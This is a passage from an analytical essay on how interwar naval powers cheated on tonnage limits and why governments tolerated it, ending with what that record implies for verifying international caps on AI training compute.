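Even on the modest assumption, a violation matters much more at sea than in the nuclear example. The hidden warheads came to 12.5 per cent of the rival's legal force, about the same proportion as the excess in the heavy cruisers. They reduced the state's surviving force by 4 per cent, and the state could still have destroyed its rival. At sea, a 15 per cent improvement in every ship raises the cheat's fighting strength by 15 to 32 per cent, and the loser has no equivalent of missile submarines with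 which to retaliate.

The square law exaggerates how precisely anyone can know this. It assumes that all the ships are in range and firing steadily from the start, and that damage accumulates smoothly. Real fleets came into action a few ships at a time, in smoke, bad light or darkness. With only two or three ships on a side, one lucky hit could outweigh an advantage in tonnage. The law also ignores repair yards and replacements, which did more to decide the Pacific war than any single battle.

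### The overweight ships in battle

The fleet battle both navies had planned for never took place, so nobody can test the 70 per cent figure directly. But several of the overweight ships fought, and the results suggest how much their extra weight was worth.

On 24 May 1941, the *Bismarck* and the heavy cruiser *Prinz Eugen* met the British battlecruiser *Hood* and battleship *Prince of Wales* in the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland. By the square law the British should have won, since they had two capital ships to one. Within about eight minutes, a shell from the *Bismarck* reached one of the *Hood*'s magazines and the ship blew up, killing all but three of more than 1,400 men. The *Prince of Wales*, so new that some of its guns kept failing, broke off the action.

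The *Bismarck*'s illegal tonnage contributed little to the sinking of the *Hood*. The *Hood* was about as heavy and also carried eight guns of the same calibre, but the Royal Navy had designed her during the First World War, with a thinner deck. A 35,000-ton *Bismarck* with the same guns could have fired the same shell. The extra weight did not save the German operation either. Three hits from the *Prince of Wales* deprived the *Bismarck* of so much fuel that her admiral gave up the raid and made for France.

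The *Bismarck*'s excess tonnage probably helped to keep her afloat, but once she could not steer, the better protection only delayed her sinking. On 26 May a torpedo from a British biplane jammed her rudders, and the next morning two battleships caught up with her, including the *Rodney*, which kept to the Washington limit. British shells hit the *Bismarck* about 400 times. She took almost two hours to sink, but her main guns had fallen silent after about 45 minutes.

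Italy's Zara-class cruisers made good use of their illegal tonnage by carrying thicker armour, but it gave them no advantage at Cape Matapan on 28 March 1941. An aircraft from the carrier *Formidable* hit the *Pola* with one torpedo at dusk and stopped her. The Italian admiral sent the *Zara*, the *Fiume* and some destroyers back to help. British ships had found the *Pola* by radar, and three battleships opened fire on the rescuers from less than 4,000 yards. The Italian crews had not trained to fight with their heavy guns at night, and the guns still pointed fore and aft. The British wrecked both cruisers within minutes and later sank the *Pola*.

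Armour of 150 millimetres was meant to resist the guns of other cruisers. No armour that a cruiser of 10,000 or 12,000 tons could carry would have stopped a 15-inch shell at that distance. But extra weight may have helped the battleship *Vittorio Veneto*, which was several thousand tons over the limit. An aircraft torpedo hit her the same day and she took on some 4,000 tons of water, but she still reached port. However, lighter battleships also survived single torpedoes.

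The Japanese cruisers had their greatest success off Savo Island, in the Solomons, in the early hours of 9 August 1942. Vice Admiral Mikawa Gunichi led seven cruisers and a destroyer past the Allied patrols. In little more than half an hour of fighting they sank or fatally damaged four heavy cruisers, three American and one Australian, and killed about a thousand men. Mikawa lost no ships in the action.

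Mikawa won because he achieved surprise, and because his lookouts, flares and gun crews were ready for a night action when the Allied crews were not. His flagship, the *Chokai*, was the only ship present from the Myoko, Takao and Mogami classes, which should have contributed most if illegal tonnage had been decisive. Four of the others were older, smaller heavy cruisers, which also weighed more than Japan had declared but were lighter than the ships they sank. Two were light cruisers from around 1920.

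The *Yamato* broke no treaty, but she is the extreme test of how much a battleship gained from extra size, since she weighed 83 per cent more than the old limit. She never fought an enemy battleship. On 7 April 1945 the Japanese navy sent her towards Okinawa with almost no air cover. Several hundred American carrier aircraft sank her in about two hours with roughly ten torpedoes and half a dozen bombs, for the loss of ten aircraft.

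There is no good evidence that a version of the same ship built within treaty limits would have changed the outcome of any of these engagements. But the engagements are few, surprise, weather and luck played a large part in them, and they cannot show what a few thousand extra tons would have done in a daylight battle between whole fleets.

### Gains that no tonnage limit caught

Japan's real advantages early in the war came from things the treaties did not measure. Its newest 24-inch torpedo burned its fuel in pure oxygen, ran some 20 kilometres at 48 knots and carried half a tonne of explosive. No American torpedo performed nearly as well. On 30 November 1942, off Tassafaronga on Guadalcanal, eight Japanese destroyers fought five American cruisers and six destroyers. The Japanese lost one ship, but their torpedoes sank a heavy cruiser and crippled three more.

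The torpedo tubes were among the additions that took the *Myokos* past 10,000 tons, but they were a small part of the excess. Each torpedo weighed 2.7 tonnes, so a cruiser with 24 of them carried about 65 tonnes, plus the launchers. A designer who had to keep to 10,000 tons could have saved that weight by giving up a gun turret. Destroyers of legal size could also carry the same torpedo.

Skill in night fighting did not count toward the treaties' tonnage limits. The Japanese navy had trained for it since the 1920s, often in rough weather and with some loss of life, because its plan to wear down a larger fleet depended on it. An inspector with access to every Japanese dockyard would have measured the ships correctly but learned nothing about the crews' skill.

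The treaties limited aircraft almost as little. They capped the tonnage of carriers but not the number, range or quality of their aircraft, and they did not cover land-based aircraft. On 10 December 1941, land-based Japanese naval bombers flying from Indochina sank the *Prince of Wales* and the battlecruiser *Repulse* off Malaya, losing three planes.

Finkelstein expected something similar under any limit on numbers. He wrote that defence ministries would naturally try to build bigger, faster and newer weapons within the total they had accepted, and that this was no sign of bad faith. Missile accuracy affects a nuclear balance as the torpedo affected a naval one, by making each permitted weapon worth more.

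The illegal tonnage still mattered even though these other gains were larger, because the gains multiply in Lanchester's rule. Suppose that torpedoes and night training made Japanese ships 30 per cent better. Six of them would fight like 6.8, just short of the seven that the planners wanted. If illegal weight added 15 per cent, they would fight like 7.3. The percentages are invented, but they show that an American admiral who knew how good the torpedoes were would have had reason to tolerate less cheating on tonnage. In fact, the US Navy badly underestimated the torpedoes until well into the war.

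Advantages of this kind could also disappear quickly, whereas a ship's extra tons lasted as long as the ship. American crews learned to use radar at night. On 6 August 1943, in Vella Gulf in the Solomons, six American destroyers surprised four Japanese destroyers in the dark and sank three with torpedoes and gunfire, suffering no losses.

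## Why governments let suspected violations pass

The naval powers signed treaties without inspectors, and when they later suspected a violation they seldom did anything about it. They did this even though a state without assured retaliation can safely miss very little cheating, which should have led them to demand inspectors or refuse to sign.

| Case | Size of the violation | Evidence abroad | First suspicion | Response |
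|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's cruisers | 10–15% over the limit as built; the Mogamis 29% over their declared weight | Published figures and views from the quay | 1935, for the *Mogami* | Britain and the United States matched her guns within the treaty |
| Italy's cruisers and battleships | 13–17% for the Zaras, 14–16% for the Littorios | A cruiser's hull in a British dry dock; nothing comparable for the battleships | August 1936, for the *Gorizia* | No formal complaint |
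| Japan's Pacific islands | Probably none until 1940 | Rumour and a closed door | Late 1920s | Questions from the League; no American denunciation |
| Germany's warships | About 20% for the battleships, perhaps 40% for the *Hipper* | False declarations, doubted by some intelligence officers | Early 1937, for the *Bismarck* | The Admiralty kept its innocent explanation |
| The *Yamato* | 83% over a limit that no longer bound Japan | Rumour and a refusal to answer | 1936 | Three powers raised the battleship limit in 1938 |

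The powers did not respond more strongly when they had better evidence. British officials could see the *Gorizia*'s whole hull, but their government did not complain, while Britain, France and the United States changed a treaty because of rumours about the *Yamato* and an unhelpful letter from Tokyo. The *Yamato* mattered more than a few overweight cruisers because she might outclass every battleship afloat. The escalator clause also let the powers respond to her without having to accuse Japan of anything. The Washington treaty had no such clause for a cruiser 1,700 tons over the limit.

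Foreign governments did not suspect several of the violations. There is no sign that any of them doubted the stated weight of the *Myokos* or the *Littorio* while the limits were in force. Officials abroad are on record as suspecting only three real breaches at the time, those of the *Mogami*, the *Gorizia* and the *Bismarck*. Four explanations for their inaction are plausible, but there are too few cases to prove any of them.

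### Time to build an answer

Battleships took years to build. A government that noticed a rival's ship early could hope to finish its own before the new ship did much harm. Counting from the day the rival lays the keel, the period of danger is

exposure = time to notice + time to decide + time to build an answer − time the rival takes to build

The United States commissioned the *Iowa*, its first battleship under the new 45,000-ton limit, 63 months after Japan laid the *Yamato*'s keel. Japan had completed the *Yamato* in 49 months, 14 months before the *Iowa* was commissioned. About three of the 63 months passed before Japan refused to answer, and another four or five before the powers agreed on the new limit. An American yard laid the *Iowa*'s keel two years later and took only 32 months to build her.

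At the same pace, a ship begun in July 1938 would have been ready in March 1941, nine months before the *Yamato*. The designers had not finished their work in July 1938, so that date is too early. But even if finishing the drawings had delayed the start by a year, the exposure would have lasted about three months instead of 14. Slow construction gave the Americans most of the time they needed, but they wasted much of it.

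This explanation works less well for ships that were secretly overweight. An attaché could report a new keel within months, but nobody could weigh a hull until it was afloat, and few people could even then. Officers in naval intelligence doubted the *Bismarck*'s figures by early 1937, just early enough for Britain to respond. Britain's own *King George V* took about four years to build, so if the Admiralty had believed the doubters and begun a stronger ship at once, that ship could have been ready in 1941, the year the *Bismarck* went to sea against Britain.

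A better argument for letting suspected violations pass is that small excesses add up slowly, which leaves time to detect them. If Japan had made every new battleship 17 per cent too heavy and built one a year, it would have needed nine ships to gain the 52,500 tons that separated a 60 per cent fleet from a 70 per cent one. If foreign navies had a one in five chance of detecting the excess in each ship, they would have had a 67 per cent chance of catching Japan by the fifth ship, when it had gained just over half of that tonnage, and an 87 per cent chance by the ninth.

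That calculation assumes that each ship offers a separate chance of detection, which is doubtful when a navy hides the weight of all its ships in the same way. Japan completed eight overweight heavy cruisers before the *Mogami* aroused suspicion. A government that relied on time to expose violations would have needed better means of detection each year, but detection in Japan became harder as the navy closed its yards to visitors.

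### Shipyards as a reserve of strength

The United States had no force that could punish an attacker after a lost battle, but it could outbuild anyone in the long run. Costlow (2022) argues in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* that this capacity helped drive Japan and Britain to negotiate in 1921. When the Americans would not move from a 60 per cent ratio, Navy Minister Katō consulted the navy's leaders in Tokyo. They still considered 70 per cent essential, but they accepted less because they believed a failed conference would bring a fiercer building race that Japan could not win.

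The Two-Ocean Navy Act of July 1940 showed the scale of building that governments had feared. It authorised 1,325,000 tons of new American warships, about 1.7 times the whole fleet that the treaties had allowed Japan. Japan's twelve large cruisers together exceeded their declared weights by about 21,000 tons, less than 2 per cent of that programme. A country able to build on this scale could overlook a good deal of cheating and still win a long war.

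Ships on order cannot fight, and new battleships take years to arrive, so a rival who sees them coming has a reason to strike first. A missile submarine can retaliate on the day of an attack, so an attacker gains nothing by hurrying. Japan's government saw the American programme as a reason to hurry. A document of September 1941, which Costlow quotes, warned that American naval power would overtake Japan's after the following autumn, and that Japan would then have to surrender without a fight. The programme did not deter Japan's leaders, and it gave them a deadline. That summer's oil embargo had given them another, so the shipbuilding was only part of the reason for war.

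American governments were also probably not relying deliberately on their shipyards as a reserve, because they left the yards short of work for most of the period. According to Costlow, Congress hesitated to pay for ships that the next treaty might oblige the navy to scrap. The arms control scholar Michael Krepon points out in *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012) that even in 1936, with Japan about to be free of all limits, the United States did not plan to reach full treaty strength until 1942.

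The low building rate also weakened American diplomacy. The California State College at Los Angeles Foundation, in its 1968 study for ACDA, found that the American government had no leverage to keep Japan in the treaty system during the talks of 1935 and 1936. The Foundation thought Roosevelt could have threatened a new naval race if he had had more freedom at home. Japan had believed that threat in 1921 because the American ships were already under construction.

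A navy with unused treaty tonnage could respond to an overweight foreign cruiser by building a cruiser of its own, without breaking the treaty or having to prove a violation. The United States similarly built the Brooklyn class in response to the *Mogami*, though because of her guns rather than her weight.

### What the treaties were worth

A government might also have tolerated a violation because it cared more about keeping the treaty than about the hidden tonnage. Under the final Washington terms, according to Arms Control Wonk, the United States gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000. The cruiser tonnage that Japan hid, 21,000 tons, was 5 per cent of what it gave up. On those figures, an American official who knew everything about the cruisers should still have wanted to keep the treaty.

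The figures overstate what the treaty achieved, however, because they include old ships and ships Japan might never have finished. Katō had designed the eight-eight plan, yet when the American invitation arrived he said there was no chance of building the ships and that he wanted to scrap the plan. Costlow concludes that the treaty mostly recorded decisions governments had already made because they lacked money. That may be right for 1922, but it is less convincing for the years after the Japanese economy recovered, when Japan was building almost everything it was allowed and the United States was not. The ACDA study suggests that the gap between what the two navies were building might have been much wider without the limits on Japan.

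The treaty also made misjudgment less dangerous. The historian Arthur Tiedemann, quoted in Arms Control Wonk, judged that it made the home territories of both the United States and Japan safe. Japan had too few battleships and carriers to invade the eastern Pacific, and the American fleet could hardly operate in the western Pacific without better bases. If the Americans had misjudged Japan's cruisers and lost a battle as a result, they might have lost the Philippines and Guam, but not California, whereas a nuclear power that misjudges an enemy's first strike could lose its cities. How much cheating a state can tolerate depends on what it stands to lose as well as on whether it can retaliate, and distance gave the Americans some of the safety that their weapons could not. The people of the western Pacific had no such protection, and Tiedemann thought the treaty left Japan in control of East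 Asian waters.

The doubts about the *Mogami* and the *Gorizia* both arose after Japan had given notice of withdrawal, when the treaty system was already ending. A formal charge could not have saved the system and would have started a quarrel over rules that were about to lapse. This does not explain the case of the *Bismarck*, because Britain's agreement with Germany still had more than two years to run when the first doubts arose.

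### What a cheater has to fear

Fred Iklé was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked closely with the American armed forces. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he made the general argument that the risk of detection deters a violator only if the violator expects the consequences to outweigh the gains. He considered four possible consequences: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the balance, and measures that go further.

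Fred Iklé argued in "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961) that detecting a violation was only half the problem, because a cheater could also plan how to discourage, avoid or absorb the response. Most of the debate at the time was about a nuclear test ban and whether instruments could detect a secret explosion. Iklé expected little from world opinion because people would soon forget the violation. He thought political and economic sanctions would work better on cautious governments than on adventurous ones, and that the injured country might forgo them to protect policies it cared about more.

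Iklé's distinction between restoring the balance and going beyond it matters most for the naval cases. If the worst that can happen to a cheater is that his rivals catch up, he loses nothing by trying. Iklé described the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter him, the injured country must show that it is willing both to spend more on defence and to risk a sharper arms race.

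A little algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose that cheating brings a gain G if nobody detects it, that the chance of detection is p, and that a detected cheater loses the gain and also suffers a penalty P. Cheating stops paying when

p > G ÷ (G + P)

With no penalty, the cheater still gains slightly on average, even when the chance of detection is 99 per cent. The last column of the table covers the case in which the injured government acts on only half of the violations it detects.

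| Penalty compared with the gain | Detection needed if every finding brings a response | Detection needed if half do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, merely to break even | Cheating always pays |
| Half as large | 67% | Cheating always pays |
| Equal | 50% | 100% |
| Three times as large | 25% | 50% |

The naval treaties were near the top of this table. The escalator clause and the Brooklyn-class cruisers only let other powers catch up. The only real penalty was an American building race, which looked unlikely while American slipways were idle in the 1920s and early 1930s. Inspectors with access to every dockyard would have raised the chance of detection (p), but on this reasoning they would have deterred nobody unless someone was also prepared to raise the penalty (P).

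The algebra does not explain why the cheating stayed so small. With so little punishment to fear, Japan could have built 14,000-ton cruisers in the 1920s, and Britain and the United States could have cheated regularly. Some of the restraint served to conceal cheating, since a larger excess is harder to hide. But Britain and the United States had no plan to deceive, apart from their convenient readings of what counted as a ton, and fear of punishment can hardly explain their restraint. Governments also keep treaties because the terms suit them, or because their own legislatures and newspapers would expose a breach. Iklé's argument does not cover these reasons because it is about a government that already wants to cheat.

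Forty years later, Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, asked whether the problem had become easier. He counted nine changes, including more than thirty new agreements, permanent bodies to oversee them, wider use of sanctions and a larger role for the UN Security Council. He still concluded that the problem had "changed hardly at all". Some states signed agreements intending to cheat, and there were few examples of restoring compliance without a change of regime.

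He observed that when many states join an agreement, a violation may threaten only one or two of them, and the others have little reason to act. The Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, he noted, took little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states took little in Iraq's. Similarly, Italy's heavy cruisers chiefly threatened France, so Britain, which had one of them in dock, had less reason to act.

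Roberts also pointed out that allies might not believe the accuser, a difficulty Iklé had not foreseen. By 2001 several American allegations of cheating had failed to convince friendly governments, which may also have found it easier to dispute the evidence than to act on it. France's insistence in March 1938 that it could not be certain about Japanese battleships may be an early example, since France had its own reasons to keep the limit.

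### Inspectors in Germany

When the Allies disarmed Germany after 1919, they had the inspectors that the naval treaties lacked. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) gives the fullest recent account of this disarmament as a compliance problem and compares it with three later cases. The Treaty of Versailles cut the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, heavy artillery, military aircraft and submarines. Allied control commissions could go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked.

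In practice, inspectors had less access. The Allies let Germany appoint a committee to liaise with them, and its first head was a Prussian general who detested the treaty. Liaison officers delayed visits or blocked them, citing safety, and staff at German factories and barracks almost always knew of "surprise" inspections in advance. For most of 1923, after French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany refused to admit inspectors from either country.

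The inspectors nevertheless found clear evidence that Germany was not complying. In December 1924 they reported that Germany had rebuilt its forbidden General Staff, was training volunteers, still held surplus weapons, and had failed to reorganise its police or stop trading in arms.

The Allies did little about Germany's disarmament violations. They were due to leave the northern Rhineland in January 1925 if German disarmament was satisfactory, and at first they stayed. Germany then proposed a security pact for western Europe, which the powers concluded at Locarno that October. Allied troops left the zone at the end of January 1926 with most of the violations uncorrected, and the inspectors left a year later. In December 1926 Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of the German government, described his country's evasions in a speech to the German parliament. The speech changed nothing, because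 the Allies had known about all of them for years except the secret work with Soviet Russia.

Stronger threats had worked earlier. At Spa in 1920 and in the London ultimatum of 1921, Britain and France threatened to occupy German territory, and Germany quickly conceded much of what they demanded. This illustrates Iklé's argument, since the German army feared occupation far more than discovery. But the threat was expensive to carry out, caused lasting resentment, and depended on two governments with different aims. France wanted a Germany too weak to attack it again. Britain worried more about Soviet Russia and a dominant France, and by the mid-1920s many in London thought the treaty was too harsh to enforce strictly.

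Inspection did hinder German rearmament, although it missed some violations. Krupp, the largest arms firm, had to design its guns and tanks under a false name, and other work moved to the Netherlands, Sweden and Russia. After the commissions left, the design office returned to Krupp's main works at Essen and research sped up. But the inspectors never discovered the tanks that Krupp was developing as "light, medium and heavy tractors". The Allied picture of German violations was accurate about men, police and existing weapons but much less so about designs for the next generation, so the ACDA study was too generous in calling it remarkably accurate.

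The ACDA study argues that as late as 1930 the German violations hardly affected the security of the former Allies. Koch and colleagues agree that no single violation had a dramatic military effect, but argue that together they laid the foundation for the rearmament of the 1930s. These views are compatible, because a government that judges each violation separately may find every one tolerable and still end up facing an army it would never have agreed to.

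### How much was lack of will

The Allies' weak will explains most of what happened under the Treaty of Versailles after 1924. They had the facts, a legal remedy and overwhelming force, but stopped using them because they were tired and divided. Koch and colleagues found a similar imbalance in three of their four cases, where the violator usually cared more about breaking the agreement than the other side cared about keeping it.

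The fourth case, which ended differently, began in 1983, when the United States discovered a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. It demanded the radar's complete removal and held to that demand until Mikhail Gorbachev's government agreed in 1989. Gorbachev's arrival probably mattered as much as American persistence. But the Americans could also persist because they had a secure retaliatory force that one radar could not soon endanger. They pressed the matter to the end even though they could have ignored the violation more safely than a state without such a force. A naval power in the 1930s that pushed as hard risked losing the limits on every fleet, with nothing in reserve if the quarrel turned into war.

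For the naval treaties, it is much harder to prove that governments lacked the will to act. Inaction shows weak will only if the government believed there was a violation. The Admiralty misjudged the *Bismarck* and had no proof against the *Mogami*. Officials both believed there was a violation and had proof of it only in the case of the *Gorizia*, and Britain's reasons for staying silent about that ship are unknown.

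Weak will is easier to see in shipbuilding than in diplomacy. Voters and legislatures in Britain and the United States kept favouring naval cuts after Japan had begun to expand, which, according to the ACDA study, made rearmament politically difficult even when no new treaty was possible. The democracies could have built enough legal ships to offset all the illegal tonnage in the table, but for years they did not fund them.

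### What historians have blamed

The ACDA study warned that the interwar treaties could supply a precedent for nearly any sophisticated argument, and later writers have used them that way. The study itself concluded that the signatories had honoured the naval treaties and that supervision bore no meaningful relationship to compliance.

Later evidence on tonnage overturns the study's first conclusion and weakens its second. Japan, Italy and Germany all cheated on naval agreements they had accepted freely, so the study's contrast between imposed and negotiated agreements loses most of its naval support. The contrast still has some support on land, where the study found no breaches of the agreements that demilitarised Spitsbergen and the Åland Islands, even though neither had inspectors. But a fort on a small island is far easier to notice than 1,500 extra tons in a cruiser, so those cases do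 not show that a tonnage limit can work without checks. The study's judgements on the Pacific islands before 1940 and on American underbuilding remain more credible.

In the 1980s, while Washington was arguing over Soviet compliance, Robin Ranger and Charles Fairbanks read the same history as a warning. They argued that the democracies had failed to enforce the treaties and that dictatorships had taken advantage. That view persists. In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, Dodge (2026) traces what she regards as a century of American illusions about arms control and says she wants Washington to appoint a "red team" to challenge them. Costlow argues more mildly that the habit of restraint outlived the conditions that had justified it.

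Other accounts emphasize politics and strategy, including Kaufman's *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990), Emily Goldman's *Sunken Treaties* (1994) and Joseph Maiolo's work on the Admiralty and Germany. They argue that the treaties depended on whether the powers' aims were compatible, and broke down when those aims changed. Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation to London in 1930 and later ran the War Department, also refused to blame the treaties for America's weak fleet. In his memoirs, which Arms Control Wonk quotes, he blamed Congress and the President, "supported by the public".

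The enforcement school has a strong case over Versailles and a plausible one over the *Gorizia*. Its case is weaker for ships whose violations went undetected, because even a firmer government could not have punished a violation it did not know about. The political reading better explains how the system ended. Japan left because it wanted parity, Germany cancelled its agreement in the quarrel over Poland, and the remaining agreements lapsed when war broke out. No power gave up a naval treaty because it had been caught cheating or had caught another power doing so.

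## What the naval record implies for verifying limits on AI

No treaty yet limits the computing power that a state or company may use to train an AI model. Researchers have drafted several such treaties and have begun to cite the naval treaties as precedents. The comparison is useful in some respects, but a model takes months to train, while a battleship took years to build, and AI technology improves much faster than warships did.

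### The Washington treaty as a precedent

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, draws on eight earlier agreements to consider how a limit on AI should end. He includes the Washington treaty because it set numerical limits on technology that did not yet exist, which he compares to a cap on training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. He recommends a five-year agreement that the parties could extend by two years and could withdraw from at four months' notice after extraordinary events.

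Japan gave notice of termination on 29 December 1934, less than thirteen years after signing the treaty, not at the end of a 24-year period as Finke writes. The treaty ended two years after the notice. A treaty that had held for 24 years would be a much stronger precedent.

Finke would leave a withdrawal clause out of an AI treaty if every state able to build advanced AI had joined, partly because of the Washington treaty's "relative success". That treaty kept its members until the end of 1936, but Japan and Italy built overweight ships while they belonged to it. States that may not leave a treaty can still violate it, and the other members find violations harder to detect than a formal notice of withdrawal.

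The treaty's limits were also less futuristic than Finke suggests. It limited ships not yet built to 35,000 tons, but British yards had already exceeded that. The *Hood*, finished in 1920, weighed more than 40,000 tons, and Britain was allowed to keep her. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes something similar for AI. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ calculations but allow existing models to stay in use. The open models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B each took four or five times that many calculations to train. When a limit is below the state of the art, every party already knows exactly how to break it.

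### A race for a lasting monopoly

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) starts from nuclear arms control but doubts that its political basis carries over to AI. Some nuclear agreements rested on each side's acceptance that the other could destroy it. An AI race that could end in a durable monopoly, he writes, "may offer no comparable basis for restraint". A leader who expects to win permanently has no reason to help a rival monitor its work. Daley therefore examines a weaker bargain, in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance without capping them. He thinks this is plausible if neither side expects a small, temporary lead to become permanent.

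The naval treaties show that states can agree to limits without mutual vulnerability, even when one of them, the United States, could have outbuilt the rest. But American voters did not want to pay for naval supremacy, and it would not have been permanent, because a beaten rival could rebuild its navy. The precedent is therefore weakest in the case that worries Daley most, where an AI leader expects its lead to pay for itself and never end.

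### Tons and calculations

| Naval treaties | Limits on AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Tonnage | Training compute | A ship carries her weight for life, but a training run leaves only records |
| Ship quality | Algorithmic efficiency | Efficiency multiplies within a year |
| Shipyards | Data centres | A data centre that serves customers can switch to training quickly |
| About three to five years to build a battleship | Months to train a model | Governments have far less time to notice and respond |

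A verifier can estimate training compute from four quantities:

training compute = chips × calculations per chip per second × share of that speed achieved × seconds

The H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 320 chips would reach the limit of 10²⁴ calculations in three months. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 such chips at about $500,000 in 2025, so the equipment for a violation would cost about $10 million.

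A surveyor could weigh the *Gorizia* in dry dock nearly five years after Italy finished her. An AI training run, by contrast, produces a file whose size does not show how long the training lasted. A verifier who arrives after the run has to reconstruct it from logs, witnesses or records of power use.

Governments would also argue about what counts, as the navies argued about feed water. Daley points out that some models gain new abilities by doing more calculations when they answer a question, without new training. A cap on training would not count those calculations, much as standard displacement did not count the fuel a ship needed to reach a battle. A developer could also train one model in several stages, each below the cap, much as Japan's refit added 680 tons to cruisers that were already overweight. An AI treaty would therefore have to count all the training in a model's history.

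Data centres, unlike shipyards, are useful without breaking the treaty. Scher and colleagues would let them keep running existing models for customers, but concede that this shortens the time a state would need to break out of the treaty. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. The nearest naval equivalent is Japan's submarine tenders, lawful ships that a yard could turn into aircraft carriers in about a year.

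Engineers might be able to make the conversion harder. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour restricting the connections between groups of chips. The chips in a group of 128 could exchange data freely with each other but send very little outside the group. These limited connections would be enough to deliver text to customers, but not to train a large model efficiently across many groups.

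The shorter timescale of AI development matters more than any of these differences. In 1938 Britain, France and the United States agreed on a higher battleship limit nearly eight months after Japan laid the *Yamato*'s keel, but more than three years before the ship was finished. If a state trained a forbidden model in three months and its rivals took eight to agree on a response, they would start responding five months after the model was finished. They might also need to build a data centre to train their own. According to Finke, the fastest build of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest current plan for one that draws a gigawatt would take twelve.

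### What a 10 per cent overrun is worth

Algorithmic efficiency is how much AI capability a given amount of compute yields. Scher and colleagues, citing earlier research, put its historical growth at threefold a year, which means that developers need a third as many calculations each year to reach the same capability. A cheater who uses too much compute therefore reaches today what an honest rival will reach later with better methods:

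months gained = 12 × ln(compute used ÷ compute allowed) ÷ ln(yearly growth in efficiency)

If efficiency grows threefold a year, exceeding a compute limit by 10 per cent gives a lead of 12 × 0.095 ÷ 1.10, or about one month. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, the lead would be about three weeks. Faster progress makes cheating on compute less valuable because honest rivals catch up sooner.

| Compute used, as a multiple of the cap | Months gained if efficiency triples each year | Months gained if it grows sixfold |
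|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 25 | 15 |
| 100 | 50 | 31 |

The formula treats compute and efficiency as interchangeable. That is reasonable for small differences but doubtful at the bottom of the table, where a very large run might produce abilities that better methods alone would not.

Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. At threefold annual growth, a cheater would need 90 per cent more compute than the cap allowed to close that gap. The figure is probably higher, because the present lead arose while both countries were also adding compute. Japan could have had the fleet its planners wanted by exceeding its tonnage limits uniformly by 17 per cent. By this measure, the American government could tolerate a much larger percentage of cheating on compute than on tonnage, provided it has such a lead. If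 two countries were level, a gain of even one month might matter.

Small overruns also accumulate more across warships than across AI models. Nine battleships that are each 17 per cent too heavy make a fleet 17 per cent too heavy, and all nine can fight together. If a developer exceeds the cap by 10 per cent on each of five models, the newest is still only a month ahead.

### Lawful gains and hidden runs

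Efficiency gains weaken a compute cap even if everyone obeys it. If efficiency triples each year, a developer that kept to the cap throughout Finke's five years could finish with a model that would have needed 243 times the permitted compute at the start. A developer that exceeded the cap by 10 per cent could finish with the equivalent of 267 times. For this reason, Finke accepts that a cap would only slow development. Japan's torpedoes and night training similarly made ships of legal weight more effective, but warships never improved nearly this fast.

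To keep capability constant, the parties would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year. After five years, a cap of 10²⁴ calculations would have fallen to about 4 × 10²¹, which two H100s could perform in three months. That cap would be below the 10²² calculations at which Scher and colleagues would begin to monitor a run. Their plan also lets people keep up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored buildings. In less than three years, 16 chips could do what took 320 at the start.

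Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting research as well as compute. They would forbid work on more efficient general-purpose training methods and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The naval treaties had no such rule, and Japan could lawfully design the *Yamato* while the Washington treaty still prohibited building her. A ban on research would be much harder to enforce than a ban on building ships, since a researcher can work out a new method without a laboratory. But without it, the cap on compute would soon do little to limit AI. Scher and colleagues note that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of average progress.

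Lawful gains and cheating do different kinds of harm. If researchers publish a better method, every party can use it, so the cap fails to hold back dangerous AI, but the balance between the parties hardly changes. A secret training run that breaks the cap gives one party an advantage the others may not know about. A lawful method kept secret would do the same, just as Japan's oxygen-fuelled torpedo gave it a hidden advantage without breaking the naval treaties.

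A very large hidden training run would do more damage than efficiency gains, at least in the early years. A run at 100 times the cap would give its owner more than four years of progress at once. It would also occupy about 32,000 H100s for three months. The chips would cost around $1 billion and draw about 45 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling. The most dangerous violation is therefore also among the easiest to find, as Wiesner argued about large missile forces. But a state could make the run harder to find by spreading the chips over many linked sites.

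### What inspectors could detect

The fullest plan for checking such limits comes from the RAND researcher Mauricio Baker and his colleagues. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to do so:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that record power use and other physical signs
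- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Baker and colleagues aim to verify activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for three months would do about six times as many calculations as Scher and colleagues would allow. A system built for activities on that scale could work as intended and still miss a run well above that cap. Baker and colleagues also warn that methods based on random samples and estimates may not distinguish a small violation from statistical noise. An overrun of 10 per cent would be hard to prove, just as it was hard to prove that a cruiser was 10 or 15 per cent over the limit.

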